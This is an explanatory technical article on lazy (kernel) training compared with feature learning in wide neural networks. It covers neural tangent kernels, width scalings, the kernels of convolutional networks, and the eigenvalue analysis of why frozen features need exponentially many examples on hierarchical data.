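# Lazy training and feature learning in deep networks: why kernel limits of wide networks fail on hierarchical data

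## What do lazy training, feature learning and the curse of dimensionality mean?

Lazy training and feature learning are two regimes in which a very wide neural network can fit its training examples. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an animal, by computing intermediate quantities called features. In the lazy regime, the features barely change from their random starting values, and training only changes how the network combines them. In the feature-learning regime, training changes the features themselves to suit the data. The difference matters most for inputs with many variables, because the number of examples needed to learn an unrestricted function grows exponentially with the number of input variables. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality.

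Deep networks appear to escape this rule. An image from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers, has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. No realistic dataset could determine an arbitrary function of that many variables, yet networks learn to classify such images from about ten million examples. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, conclude that learnable tasks must be highly structured, and they study tasks built from a hierarchy of parts. On their synthetic data, the Random Hierarchy Model, the number of examples that deep networks needed grew only as a power of the input length when the networks learned features, but exponentially in the lazy regime, even when the architecture matched the hierarchy exactly. Ren, Dandi and Lee (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy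 Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, have since proved that, under mild conditions, training can teach a deep network these tasks efficiently. The lazy networks fail because their features are frozen, not because of infinite width alone, since *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) shows that both regimes are possible in that limit.

### Networks, weights and features

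In supervised learning, an algorithm receives P examples, each an input paired with the correct answer, and has to predict the answer for new inputs. The number of variables in one input is its dimension d. For predicting a child's height from age, d is 1, and for classifying images, d is in the thousands or more.

A network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The most common one, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The number of layers is the network's depth, and the number of neurons in a hidden layer is the network's width H. The final step is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the features, which are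 the quantities that the earlier layers compute.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers, and gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The training error is the error on the examples used for training. Large networks can bring it to zero even when the labels are random, so we can infer little from it about what a network has learned. The test error, which is the error on inputs not used in training, is the one that matters.

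In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes in the previous layer's whole output. In a convolutional layer, a neuron takes in only a small group of adjacent inputs, called a patch, such as 3 × 3 pixels. The layer applies the same weights at every position, so weights that respond to a vertical edge in one corner respond to it everywhere. Neurons in deeper layers depend on larger regions of the image. For example, a second-layer neuron that combines a 3 × 3 group of first-layer outputs depends on 5 × 5 pixels. Such an enlarged group of inputs is called a meta-patch.

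### Kernel methods

A kernel method keeps its features fixed and learns only the readout. The similarity K(x, x') of two inputs is the dot product of their features: multiply matching features and add up. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, explains why this is convenient. The best weighted sum of features can always be rewritten as a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs,

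f(x) = a₁K(x₁, x) + a₂K(x₂, x) + … + a_P K(x_P, x),

so the method never has to compute the features one by one, even if there are infinitely many.

As an example, take three training points on a line, at 0, 1 and 2, with target values 3, 0 and 3. Let the similarity halve with every unit of distance, so that K(x, x') = 2^(−|x − x'|), a version of the widely used Laplace kernel. Requiring f to match the three targets gives three linear equations, whose solution is a₁ = 4, a₂ = −4, a₃ = 4. At x = 0, for instance, the sum is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3, which matches the target. A new input at x = 3 has similarities 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 to the training points, so the prediction there is 0.5 − 1 + 2 = 1.5. At x = 10 the same formula gives about 0.01. An input far from every training point gets a prediction near zero, whatever its true value.

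### Learning curves

A learning curve plots the test error against the number of training examples P. On many real tasks the error falls roughly as P^(−β), and the exponent β measures how efficiently a method uses data. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, measured β for kernels on two image collections. They found β ≈ 0.4 for telling odd digits from even ones on MNIST (handwritten digits, d = 784), and β ≈ 0.1 for telling one group of five classes from the other five on CIFAR10 (small colour photographs, d = 3,072). The choice between a Laplace and a Gaussian kernel made almost no difference. Halving the error takes about 6 times more data at β = 0.4 and about 1,000 times more at β = 0.1.

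In some learning curves, the error instead stays near the level of random guessing and then drops steeply, as it does for deep networks on the Random Hierarchy Model. An exponent describes such a curve badly, so a more useful measure is the sample complexity P*, the number of examples at which the error falls below a chosen threshold.

### The curse of dimensionality

Kernel predictions depend on having training points nearby, and in high dimension there are almost never any. Suppose P points form a regular grid in a box with d sides of length 1. The distance δ between neighbours is then P^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes twice as many points on a line, 4 times as many in a square, 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions and 2^50 (about 10^15) times as many in 50 dimensions. Ten million points in 50 dimensions still leave neighbours 0.72 of a side length apart. The spacing of randomly placed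 points follows the same power law once P is large enough.

The distance between neighbouring points shrinks slowly as data are added, which limits learning. If we know only that the target function is Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most a constant times the change in the input, the best guarantee is β = 1/d. For d = 50, β = 0.02, and halving the error takes about 10^15 times as much data. Cagnetta and colleagues use 50 as a round figure for the true dimension of ImageNet's images, which is far below the raw number of variables. Even at that dimension, a generic task would need about e^50 examples, or 5 × 10^21, while only ten million exist.

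### Structures that make learning possible

Since networks do learn, real tasks must be easier than the generic case. Researchers have proposed several kinds of structure that could explain it:

- Smoothness: if the target function has m well-behaved derivatives, the error can fall as P^(−m/d).
- A low-dimensional surface: if the data occupy only a thin surface inside the d-dimensional space, the dimension of the surface takes the place of d.
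- Few directions: the target may depend on only a handful of weighted sums of the inputs, which a network can discover.
- Locality: the target may be a sum of terms that each involve one small patch.
- Hierarchy: the target may combine small parts into larger parts, and those into still larger ones, over several levels.

The first two partly explain why kernels work on images at all. With the raw dimensions of the data, the exponents that Spigler and colleagues measured would imply, under their theory, target functions with more than 150 continuous derivatives, which is hard to believe. They therefore estimated the dimension of the data directly, from how fast the distance between neighbours shrinks as images are added, and got about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR10. With those values, two or three derivatives are enough. For ImageNet, *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*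 (2021) gives an estimate between 26 and 43. These figures may be too low. Petrini points out that the estimates assume a smooth surface and use only a finite set of points, so stretching a surface strongly along one coordinate can make it look one-dimensional.

Smoothness and low-dimensional data cannot explain why deep networks outperform kernels. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that ordinary kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs already benefit from both, yet deep networks still beat them by a wide margin on many benchmarks. Feature learning does help when the target function depends on only a few directions of the input, but a network with one hidden layer can exploit this too, so it doesn't explain the value of depth.

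Locality comes closer. In *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021) studied kernels modelled on simple convolutional networks. They found that for a target built from small enough patches, β depends on the kernel's filter size and not on d. They derived this with heuristic methods from physics and confirmed it numerically. Sharing weights across positions did not affect β. However, a sum of separate patch terms cannot express a label that depends on how distant parts of the input fit together. The remaining candidate is hierarchy, which keeps each step local but still connects distant inputs.

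### Hierarchy

A picture of a person contains a face, a body and a background. The face consists of eyes, a nose, a mouth and ears, and each of these consists of edges and patches of texture. Language is similar, with words forming phrases and phrases forming sentences. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) gives proteins as another example, since their chains fold into local shapes that pack together into a whole. Most parts can also take several forms. Many different arrangements of edges make an eye, and the picture still shows a face if one arrangement replaces another.

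The mathematical version is a function made of smaller functions. With four inputs it could be g(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), where the label depends on all four variables but each step handles only two. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) call such functions compositionally sparse and argue in *Position* that deep learning theory has to start from this property. They restate a theorem that, to approximate such a function of d inputs to accuracy ε, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−d) weights, while a deep network whose connections follow the composition needs on the order of d·ε^(−2). For ε = 0.1 and d = 50, ignoring constants, that is 10^50 weights against 5,000.

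The theorem concerns what a network can represent, and finding the right weights from examples is a separate problem. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result implying that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every function of this kind from input-output pairs alone. Gradient descent can therefore find a hierarchical function only if the function has some further property, such as a detectable link between its small parts and the label.

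There is some direct evidence that trained networks build features in this order. Visualisations reviewed by Petrini show neurons in early layers responding to edges and neurons in deeper layers responding to shapes and whole objects. Such visualisations cannot show how many examples a network needs to form these features, or how much worse it would perform without them.

### Frozen features and changing features

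Lazy training can be used to measure that loss, because it keeps the architecture but removes the change in features. Favero explains that in a very wide network, many tiny changes to the weights can add up to a change of ordinary size in the output while barely changing the features. Training then amounts to a kernel method whose similarity measure, the neural tangent kernel, depends on the architecture and the random starting weights but not on the training data. If two drawings of an eye are dissimilar under the starting features, they will still be dissimilar at the end of training, however many faces the dataset contains.

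In the feature-learning regime, the similarity measure, or kernel, changes during training. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe an effective kernel that evolves towards the target function, which can greatly reduce the number of training examples needed when the starting kernel suits the task badly. They also note that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, treats the two regimes as the ends of one scale, called richness, which measures how much the hidden layers change during training. The experimenter sets the richness through the size of the initial weights and the learning rates, and a network of ordinary width passes smoothly from one end to the other. Away from the lazy end, the training equations become nonlinear and harder to analyse. *Investigating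 the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) treats it as an open question when learned features generalise better than fixed ones.

Feature learning does not always improve performance. According to Petrini's review of experiments, fully connected networks trained by gradient descent on images tend to perform better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks generally perform better when they learn features.

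## Why does a very wide network turn into a kernel method, and when does it not?

If a network's weights barely move during training, its output is nearly a linear function of the weights, and a model that is linear in its weights is a kernel method. Increasing the width can cause this, depending on how the experimenter scales the output and the learning rate with width.

### Linearising the output

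Write θ for the list of all weights, θ₀ for their random starting values and f(x; θ) for the output on input x. As long as θ stays close to θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀).

Each entry of the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) is the rate at which the output on x changes with one weight. The right-hand side is a linear readout with these rates as features and the weight changes θ − θ₀ as adjustable coefficients. The features can depend on x in a complicated way, but training does not change them.

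The output can still change a lot while the weights stay this close, because many tiny weight changes add up.

### How the outputs move during training

The argument is simplest for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For the squared loss ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², every weight moves according to

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ).

By the chain rule, the output on any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

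df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x') = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x').

The function K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. An error on the training example xᵢ changes the output on x in proportion to K(x, xᵢ), so if K(x, xᵢ) is zero, the example has no direct effect on x. The equation is exact for a network of any width, but K depends on the current weights, so it generally changes during training.

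If K stayed fixed, the equation would be linear and easy to solve. A network whose output starts at zero would end training at the kernel prediction that matches every training target, as in the earlier three-point example. Jacot and colleagues also showed that components of the training error with larger eigenvalues are learned first. The error splits along the kernel's principal components, and the part along a component with eigenvalue λ shrinks independently of the others, in proportion to e^(−λt). A component with λ = 0.01 therefore takes a hundred times longer to learn than one with λ = 1.

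### Counting powers of the width

Consider a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/√H) Σₕ aₕ σ(wₕ · x),

where σ is the ReLU and all the aₕ and wₕ start as random numbers of order 1. A sum of H terms with random signs typically has size √H, so the factor 1/√H keeps the initial output at order 1. The sizes of the other quantities follow from it:

- The derivative of the output with respect to one weight is of order 1/√H.
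- The kernel is a sum of about H products of two such derivatives, each of order 1/H, so it is of order 1. Because it averages over many independent neurons, it comes out nearly the same for every random start.
- Over a training time of order 1, a weight moves by the derivative times an error of order 1, which is again of order 1/√H.
- One weight's movement changes the output by (1/√H) × (1/√H) = 1/H. Gradient descent chooses the signs so that these contributions add up, and H of them change the output by order 1.
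- Each of the H terms in the kernel changes by a fraction of order 1/√H. Even if all of them changed in the same direction, the kernel would change only by order 1/√H.

So the network can fit the data while its kernel stays almost where it started. For inputs of length 1, the limiting kernel has a closed form, which Favero gives in terms of the dot product t = x · x':

K(t) = t(π − arccos t)/(2π) + [t(π − arccos t) + √(1 − t²)]/(2π).

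The first term comes from training the hidden weights and the second from training the readout. The kernel is 1 for identical inputs, about 0.47 at t = 0.5, about 0.16 for perpendicular inputs and 0 for opposite ones.

### The same argument in numbers

The case of one input variable and one training example, x = 1 with target 1, can be solved exactly. Every weight starts at +1 or −1, with a quarter of the neurons having each of the four combinations of signs. Neurons with w = −1 output zero at x = 1, and their weights never change. In the other half, the neurons with a = +1 cancel those with a = −1, so the network's output starts at 0. K(1, 1) starts at 1.

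Under gradient flow, both weights of a neuron with a = +1 grow by a factor e^s, and both weights of a neuron with a = −1 shrink in size by the factor e^(−s). The output is (√H/2) sinh(2s), and training stops when it reaches 1. The kernel is then cosh(2s) = √(1 + 4/H).

| | H = 100 | H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in each active weight | about 10% | about 1% |
| Active neurons | 50 | 5,000 |
| Output added by each active neuron | about 0.02 | about 0.0002 |
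| Output after training | 1 | 1 |
| Change in K(1, 1) | 2% | 0.02% |

With a hundred times more neurons, each weight moves ten times less, as expected from the counting argument. The kernel changes a hundred times less, whereas the 1/√H bound implies only a tenfold reduction. The kernel changes so little because the effects of growing and shrinking neurons nearly cancel. At H = 100, the growing neurons raise their share of the kernel by 22% and the shrinking ones lower theirs by 18%.

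### What has been proved

Jacot and colleagues proved that the NTK of a randomly initialized, fully connected network of any fixed depth converges to a fixed function as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. This function depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. They also proved that, in this limit, the NTK stays at that function throughout any fixed training time, provided the training errors remain bounded. Their proof takes the layer widths to infinity one after another and, for the training result, assumes a nonlinearity with a bounded second derivative, which excludes the ReLU.

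Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) removed some of these restrictions in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*. For ReLU networks whose hidden layers all have the same large but finite width, they proved that the fully trained network's prediction on a test input lies within any chosen ε of the prediction of NTK kernel regression. The required width is polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and several other quantities. Such guarantees are far from tight. Their condition for the kernel at initialisation alone requires a width of order L⁶/ε⁴ for L hidden layers, which for L = 3 and ε = 0.1 is about 7 million neurons per layer, ignoring constant factors.

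Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, proved that the NTK at initialisation also converges to a limiting kernel for essentially every standard architecture, including those with convolution, pooling and attention, and checked the computed limits against simulated networks. Yang left the proof that the kernel stays constant during training to later work.

### The role of the output scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that laziness comes from a choice of scale, often an implicit one, more than from the number of weights. Their criterion compares two relative changes during a small step of gradient descent: how much the loss falls, and how much the gradient features change. Training is lazy when the loss falls a lot while the features hardly change. For a model h with starting weights w₀, squared loss and target y, this happens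 when

‖h(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖² is much smaller than 1,

where Dh is the first derivative of the model with respect to its weights and D²h the second. The ratio is small if the output is close enough to the target, or responsive enough to the weights, that the model reaches the target before its curvature matters.

Suppose a model's output starts at zero and we multiply it by a constant α. Its first and second derivatives both grow by a factor of α, so the ratio of the second derivative to the square of the first falls as 1/α. Chizat and colleagues proved that, over a fixed training time, the weights then move by only order 1/α and the model's outputs differ from those of its linearised version by order 1/α. The theorem applies to smooth parametric models in general, including neural networks.

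The numerical example shows the same thing when its prefactor 1/√H is replaced with α/H. Training then stops when sinh(2s) = 2/α, which does not depend on the width. A network of four neurons with α = 100 changes each weight by 1%, as did the network of 10,000 neurons under the 1/√H scaling. That scaling is α/H with α = √H, so widening the network also raised α, and the larger α made it lazy.

Large starting weights have the same effect. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, doubling all the starting weights multiplies the output by four, which is equivalent to raising α fourfold. Chizat and colleagues tested this on data in 100 dimensions whose targets came from a network of three neurons. As they increased the variance of the starting weights, the trained network's test error rose until it levelled off at that of the linearised model. They also found that convolutional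 networks for images lost accuracy when made lazy.

Lazy training does not guarantee a good fit either. Chizat and colleagues proved that if the model has too few weights to match every target, lazy training converges to a local minimum, which is generally not the network's best solution.

### The kernel of a convolutional network

The width H of a convolutional layer is its number of channels, where a channel is the set of outputs that one group of shared weights produces at all positions. Arora and colleagues derived the NTK of convolutional networks as the number of channels goes to infinity. They also gave an exact algorithm that computes it for ReLU units, layer by layer from the input up.

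The formula is simplest when patches do not overlap and there is no pooling, a case that Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart (2023) analyse in *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?* Scale every patch to length 1, and let tᵢ be the dot product of the i-th patch of x with the i-th patch of x'. The recursion needs two functions,

κ₀(t) = (π − arccos t)/π and κ₁(t) = [t(π − arccos t) + √(1 − t²)]/π.

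Up to normalisation, κ₁ is the average product of a random ReLU neuron's outputs on two inputs with dot product t, and κ₀ is the average product of its slopes. The network's connections form a tree, with patches at the bottom and the output at the top. At each node, R is the similarity of the neurons' outputs, and N is the tangent kernel accumulated up to that node.

1. At a first-layer node, R = κ₁(tᵢ) and N = κ₁(tᵢ) + tᵢ κ₀(tᵢ).
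2. At a deeper node, average the R values and the N values of the nodes directly below to get R̄ and N̄. Then R = κ₁(R̄) and N = κ₁(R̄) + N̄ κ₀(R̄).
3. The NTK is the average of N over the nodes of the last hidden layer.

The kernel therefore depends on two inputs only through the dot products of their corresponding patches, and the tree determines how these combine. The NTK of a fully connected network of any depth depends only on the dot product of the whole inputs.

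Suppose a convolutional network has two hidden layers and takes an input of four patches, with each second-layer neuron covering two neighbouring patches. Suppose also that two of the four patches of x and x' are identical and the other two are perpendicular. The recursion gives K ≈ 1.84 if the identical patches are the first and second, so that (t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄) = (1, 1, 0, 0), and K ≈ 1.57 if they are the first and third. For comparison, K = 3 for an input with itself. The total dot product is 2 in both cases, so a fully connected kernel would assign them the same similarity. So would the kernel of a convolutional network with one hidden layer, which is an average of separate patch terms (about 1.16 in both cases). Only the deeper convolutional kernel gives extra similarity to matching patches in the same meta-patch. The kernel's eigenvalues show how this affects which functions it learns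 from few examples.

### What pooling adds

Without pooling, the kernel compares each patch of x only with the patch of x' at the same position. The network shares its weights across positions, but this does not affect the kernel in the infinite-width limit. Terms that link two different positions contain the product of two independent random readout weights, which averages to zero.

Global average pooling averages each channel over all positions before the readout, so all positions share the same readout weight. The terms linking different positions then remain in the kernel, which becomes an average over every pair of positions, one from each input. Suppose one image consists of two perpendicular patches, p followed by q, and a second image has q followed by p. In a network with one hidden layer and no pooling, the kernel between the two images is about 0.32, against 2 for an image with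 itself. With pooling, both values are about 1.16, so the kernel cannot distinguish the two images. This helps when position is irrelevant, as with an object that may appear anywhere in a photograph, but hurts when the order of the parts determines the label.

Pooling makes the exact kernel slower to compute, since each pair of 32 × 32 images has about a million pairs of positions. Arora and colleagues nevertheless computed it for all of CIFAR10, where pooling improved the kernel's accuracy by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points. In theory, according to Favero's review, building a symmetry into a kernel can reduce the number of examples it needs by a factor equal to the number of transformations in the symmetry. For shifts of a 32 × 32 image that factor is 1,024, which is large but not the exponential reduction needed in high dimension. Favero also notes exceptions, such as local translations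 that approximate deformations of an image, for which the gain can be exponential.

### Infinitely wide networks that learn features

The kernel limit comes from the prefactor 1/√H, and a different prefactor gives a different limit. If the prefactor on the sum over neurons is 1/H and the learning rate is multiplied by H, each neuron contributes only order 1/H to the output. To change the output by order 1, the neurons must then each change by order 1, however many there are.

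In the numerical example this means α = 1, and training stops when sinh(2s) = 2. The weights of the neurons with a = +1 grow from 1 to 2.06, and the weights of the other active neurons shrink in magnitude to 0.49. K(1, 1), with the larger learning rate included, rises from 1 to 2.24. These numbers are the same whether the network has 4 neurons or 4 billion.

| One hidden layer, width H | NTK scaling | Mean-field or maximal update scaling |
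|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the sum | 1/√H | 1/H |
| Learning rate | order 1 | order H |
| Output at the start | order 1 | order 1/√H |
| Change in each feature | order 1/√H | order 1 |
| Kernel during training, as H → ∞ | constant | changes with the data |

Researchers call this the mean-field limit for networks with one hidden layer. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* extends the idea to deeper networks. There, dividing the output by an extra √H lets the middle layers learn features at a learning rate of order 1, but the first layer's activations still change only by order 1/H. The maximal update parametrisation corrects this by also scaling up the first layer's gradient by a factor of H. Every layer then contributes a change of order 1, and the paper proves that no other stable scaling in the family it considers has this property, apart from rewritings that leave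 the training unchanged.

The family covers all scalings in which each layer's multiplier, the size of its starting weights and the learning rate are powers of the width H. From these powers the paper computes a number r such that the last hidden layer's features change by order H^(−r) during training. If r is negative, the features blow up. If r is 0, the network learns features, and if r is positive, it follows a fixed kernel. The NTK scaling has r = ½ and the maximal update scaling has r = 0. The proof assumes that the number of training steps does not grow with the width and that the nonlinearity is either tanh or a smooth approximation of the ReLU. Some condition on the nonlinearity is necessary, because a linear network with one hidden layer can learn features and follow a fixed kernel at the same time if only its first layer is trained.

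This family therefore has no intermediate regime at infinite width, but it has one at finite width. With r = 0.1 and H = 10,000 neurons, H^(−r) is about 0.4, so the features would still change considerably even though the infinite-width limit is a kernel method.

PyTorch's default scaling also leads to a kernel limit. If only a middle layer of a network of width H is trained, with a learning rate of order H^(−c), one step changes the output by order H^(1−c). To keep the output from diverging as H grows, the learning rate must shrink at least as fast as 1/H, and the hidden activations then change only by order 1/√H. This result applies to the infinite-width limit, and networks of ordinary width with the default scaling do learn features.

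When the feature kernel is fixed, pretraining also gives no benefit. In pretraining, a network learns one task, and then a new readout is trained on its features for another task. In the kernel limit, pretraining doesn't change the similarities between the features of different inputs, so the new readout performs no better than it would on an untrained network. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* shows that pretraining still doesn't help in this limit even if the whole network is trained further on the new task.

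### Corrections at finite width

The kernel of a finite-width network under the NTK scaling changes slightly during training. Earlier proofs bounded the change by order 1/√H, while experiments suggested 1/H. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, proved the 1/H bound, up to logarithmic factors, for smooth nonlinearities and training inputs that satisfy a linear independence condition. This matches the change of about 2/H in the numerical example.

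Huang and Yau describe how the NTK changes during training with a chain of equations. The NTK's change depends on the training errors and a kernel of three inputs, that kernel's change depends on a kernel of four inputs, and so on. The later kernels shrink as the width grows, so one can cut off the chain after a few steps and still approximate the finite network. The additional kernels depend on the data, which gives the network some capacity to learn features. Huang and Yau suggest that this is the likely reason finite convolutional networks outperform their limiting kernels. They also proved that gradient descent reaches zero training error once the width exceeds a constant times P³, where P is the number of training examples, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the kernel. For 50,000 examples, P³ is about 10¹⁴, so the theorem does not cover any network used in practice.

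Depth also matters, because the kernel of a very deep network varies strongly from one random start to another, even when its layers contain many neurons. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Hanin and Nica, 2019) proves this for fully connected ReLU networks without holding the depth fixed. It measures the variation at the random start by dividing the average of K(x, x)² by the square of the average of K(x, x), which gives 1 if the kernel is the same for every draw of the weights. This ratio grows like e^(5 × depth/width), up to constant factors. The exponential is 1.05 for 10 layers of 1,000 neurons and about 148 for 100 layers of 100 neurons.

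The first training step can also change the kernel by an amount comparable to its size if depth, width and input dimension are all similar. Hanin and Nica conjecture that networks with a small but nonzero ratio of depth to width have a regime of weak feature learning, since larger ratios make training numerically unstable. Their theorems do not cover convolutional networks, which are typically much wider than they are deep.

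## What can a wide convolutional network learn efficiently without learning features?

A lazy convolutional network learns efficiently when the target depends on a small group of neighbouring inputs, or is a sum of such functions. It can also learn simple interactions between distant inputs, such as the product of two of them. If the target combines the whole input in a less restricted way, the network needs an impractical number of examples, even when its layers match the target's hierarchy. These results follow from the eigenvalues of the network's fixed kernel.

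### How eigenvalues set the number of examples

Any kernel can be written as a sum of components,

K(x, x') = Λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x') + Λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x') + …,

where the numbers Λ₁ ≥ Λ₂ ≥ … are its eigenvalues and the functions φ₁, φ₂, … its eigenfunctions. Over the distribution of inputs, the eigenfunctions are uncorrelated with one another and each has a mean square of 1. The target can then be written as c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + …, plus a remainder if it contains something that the kernel cannot represent.

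With P examples, kernel regression learns roughly the P components of the target with the largest eigenvalues and misses the rest. Researchers call this preference spectral bias. Suppose the input is a point on a circle, given by its angle θ, and the kernel depends only on the difference between two angles. The eigenfunctions are then the constant function and the waves cos kθ and sin kθ, and for typical kernels the eigenvalues shrink as k grows. The waves with k = 10 rank 20th and 21st, so a target equal to cos 10θ takes about 21 examples to learn. With nine examples, the kernel learns only the waves up to k = 4.

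Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan derived a more precise version in 2020 with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Cagnetta and colleagues use it in their work on wide convolutional networks. For a kernel that fits noiseless data exactly, the formula contains a threshold T, which is the solution of

Σ Λ_ρ/(Λ_ρ + T) = P.

Each component contributes a number between 0 and 1 to this sum, close to 1 if its eigenvalue is far above T. The squared error from component ρ is c_ρ² · (T/(Λ_ρ + T))², times a factor that is the same for all components. Ignoring that factor, 0.8% of a component's squared size remains unlearned if its eigenvalue is 10T, 25% if it is T, and 83% if it is T/10.

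If the eigenvalues fall with rank ρ as ρ^(−a), then T is of order P^(−a), the size of the P-th eigenvalue. Suppose the squared coefficients c_ρ² also fall as ρ^(−b). If b − 1 < 2a, the error is about the sum of c_ρ² over ρ > P, which falls as P^(−(b−1)). For smoother targets, the small errors left in the leading components dominate, and the error falls as P^(−2a).

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that this framework needs only the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions and the target's coefficients, so it covers essentially any data distribution. The hard part is finding the eigenvalues for real data. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) approximates them from simple statistics of the inputs. For several combinations of kernel and dataset, the predicted eigenvalues matched the measured ones in fine detail.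 The match was worse for very narrow kernels, especially for high-degree eigenfunctions.

### Which results are rigorous

The firmest results concern ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖f‖² to the squared error so that the kernel does not fit noise in the labels. Caponnetto and De Vito proved an upper bound on its error in 2007 under two conditions:

- Capacity: the eigenvalues fall fast enough that Σ Λ_ρ^(1/a) is finite. A larger a means that the kernel can easily represent fewer functions.
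- Source: the target's coefficients are small where the eigenvalues are small, so that Σ c_ρ²/Λ_ρ^r is finite. A larger r means a smoother target relative to the kernel.

If λ shrinks at the best rate, P^(−a/(ar+1)), the error above the unavoidable noise falls at least as fast as P^(−ar/(ar+1)). This rate is tight for noisy labels.

An infinitely wide network trained to zero training error corresponds to the ridgeless case, λ = 0. It should do better than the bound on noiseless targets, but Cagnetta and colleagues note that there is no general rigorous result for its rate, so they rely on the rule that the kernel learns the top P components. Favero and colleagues list two special cases with proofs. The rule gives the exact exponent if the inputs lie on a regular lattice and the kernels depend only on distance. If the target is a random function whose covariance is the kernel, the sum of the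 components beyond the first P is a proven lower bound on the error.

Favero and colleagues also proved a rate for a penalty that shrinks more slowly than 1/√P, assuming the eigenfunctions can be treated as Gaussian random variables. *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) gives formulas for the test error with guarantees at finite sample sizes. These guarantees bound the formulas' relative error rather than their absolute error, so the formulas stay accurate even when the test error is close to zero.

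### The eigenvalues of a deep convolutional kernel

Cagnetta and colleagues worked out the eigenvalues for the convolutional kernel described earlier, with ReLU units, non-overlapping patches normalised to length 1 and no pooling. They assumed that the patches were independent and uniformly distributed. A normalised patch of two numbers is a point on a circle, so one angle describes it. In this case, the kernel depends only on the differences θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_p between corresponding angles of the two inputs. Its eigenfunctions are waves with one whole-number frequency per patch, and a frequency of zero means the wave does not depend on that patch.

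The eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients of the kernel, and these decay slowly only if the kernel has a sharp point somewhere. ReLU units produce such points. For a network with two hidden layers, expanding the kernel recursion near identical inputs gives

K ≈ 3 − (1/π) · mean of |θᵢ| − (2/π) · √(mean of θᵢ²).

The first hidden layer produces the term with |θᵢ|. This term has a separate kink for each patch, so it contributes only to waves that depend on a single patch, and its Fourier coefficients fall with frequency k as k^(−2). The second hidden layer produces the square root, which has a single sharp point where all p differences are zero. It contributes to waves on any combination of patches, but its coefficients fall much faster, as k^(−1−p).

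Every further layer adds a term of the same kind for each of its meta-patches. The eigenfunctions therefore form one sector per hidden layer. A wave belongs to sector l if the smallest meta-patch containing all the patches on which it depends is a meta-patch of layer l. Cagnetta and colleagues proved that for large k, the eigenvalues in sector l fall as

k^(−2ν − d_eff(l)),

where k is now the length of the vector of frequencies. The number ν measures how sharp the kernel's point is. It is 1/2 for the NTK and 3/2 if training changes only the readout. The effective dimension d_eff(l) is the number of free variables in a meta-patch of layer l. For first-layer patches of s₁ numbers and filter sizes s₂, s₃, … in the later layers, it equals (s₁ − 1) · s₂ · … · s_l, because normalising a patch removes one variable. A network with 64 inputs and six hidden layers of filter size 2 has effective dimensions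 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

Two patches can be neighbours without sharing a small meta-patch. In this network, patches 16 and 17 of the 32 lie in different halves of the tree, so a function that combines them belongs to the last sector.

The later layers need a sharp nonlinearity too. If every layer after the first uses a polynomial or another infinitely smooth function, the intermediate terms lose their sharp points and the advantage for local functions disappears.

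### Comparison with fully connected and one-layer kernels

A fully connected kernel of any depth has only the last sector. All waves with the same overall frequency k have the same eigenvalue, of order k^(−2ν−p), even if they depend on only one of the p patches. For the 64 inputs above, a wave of frequency 10 on one patch has an eigenvalue of order 10^(−33), compared with 10^(−2) for the deep convolutional kernel, ignoring constant factors.

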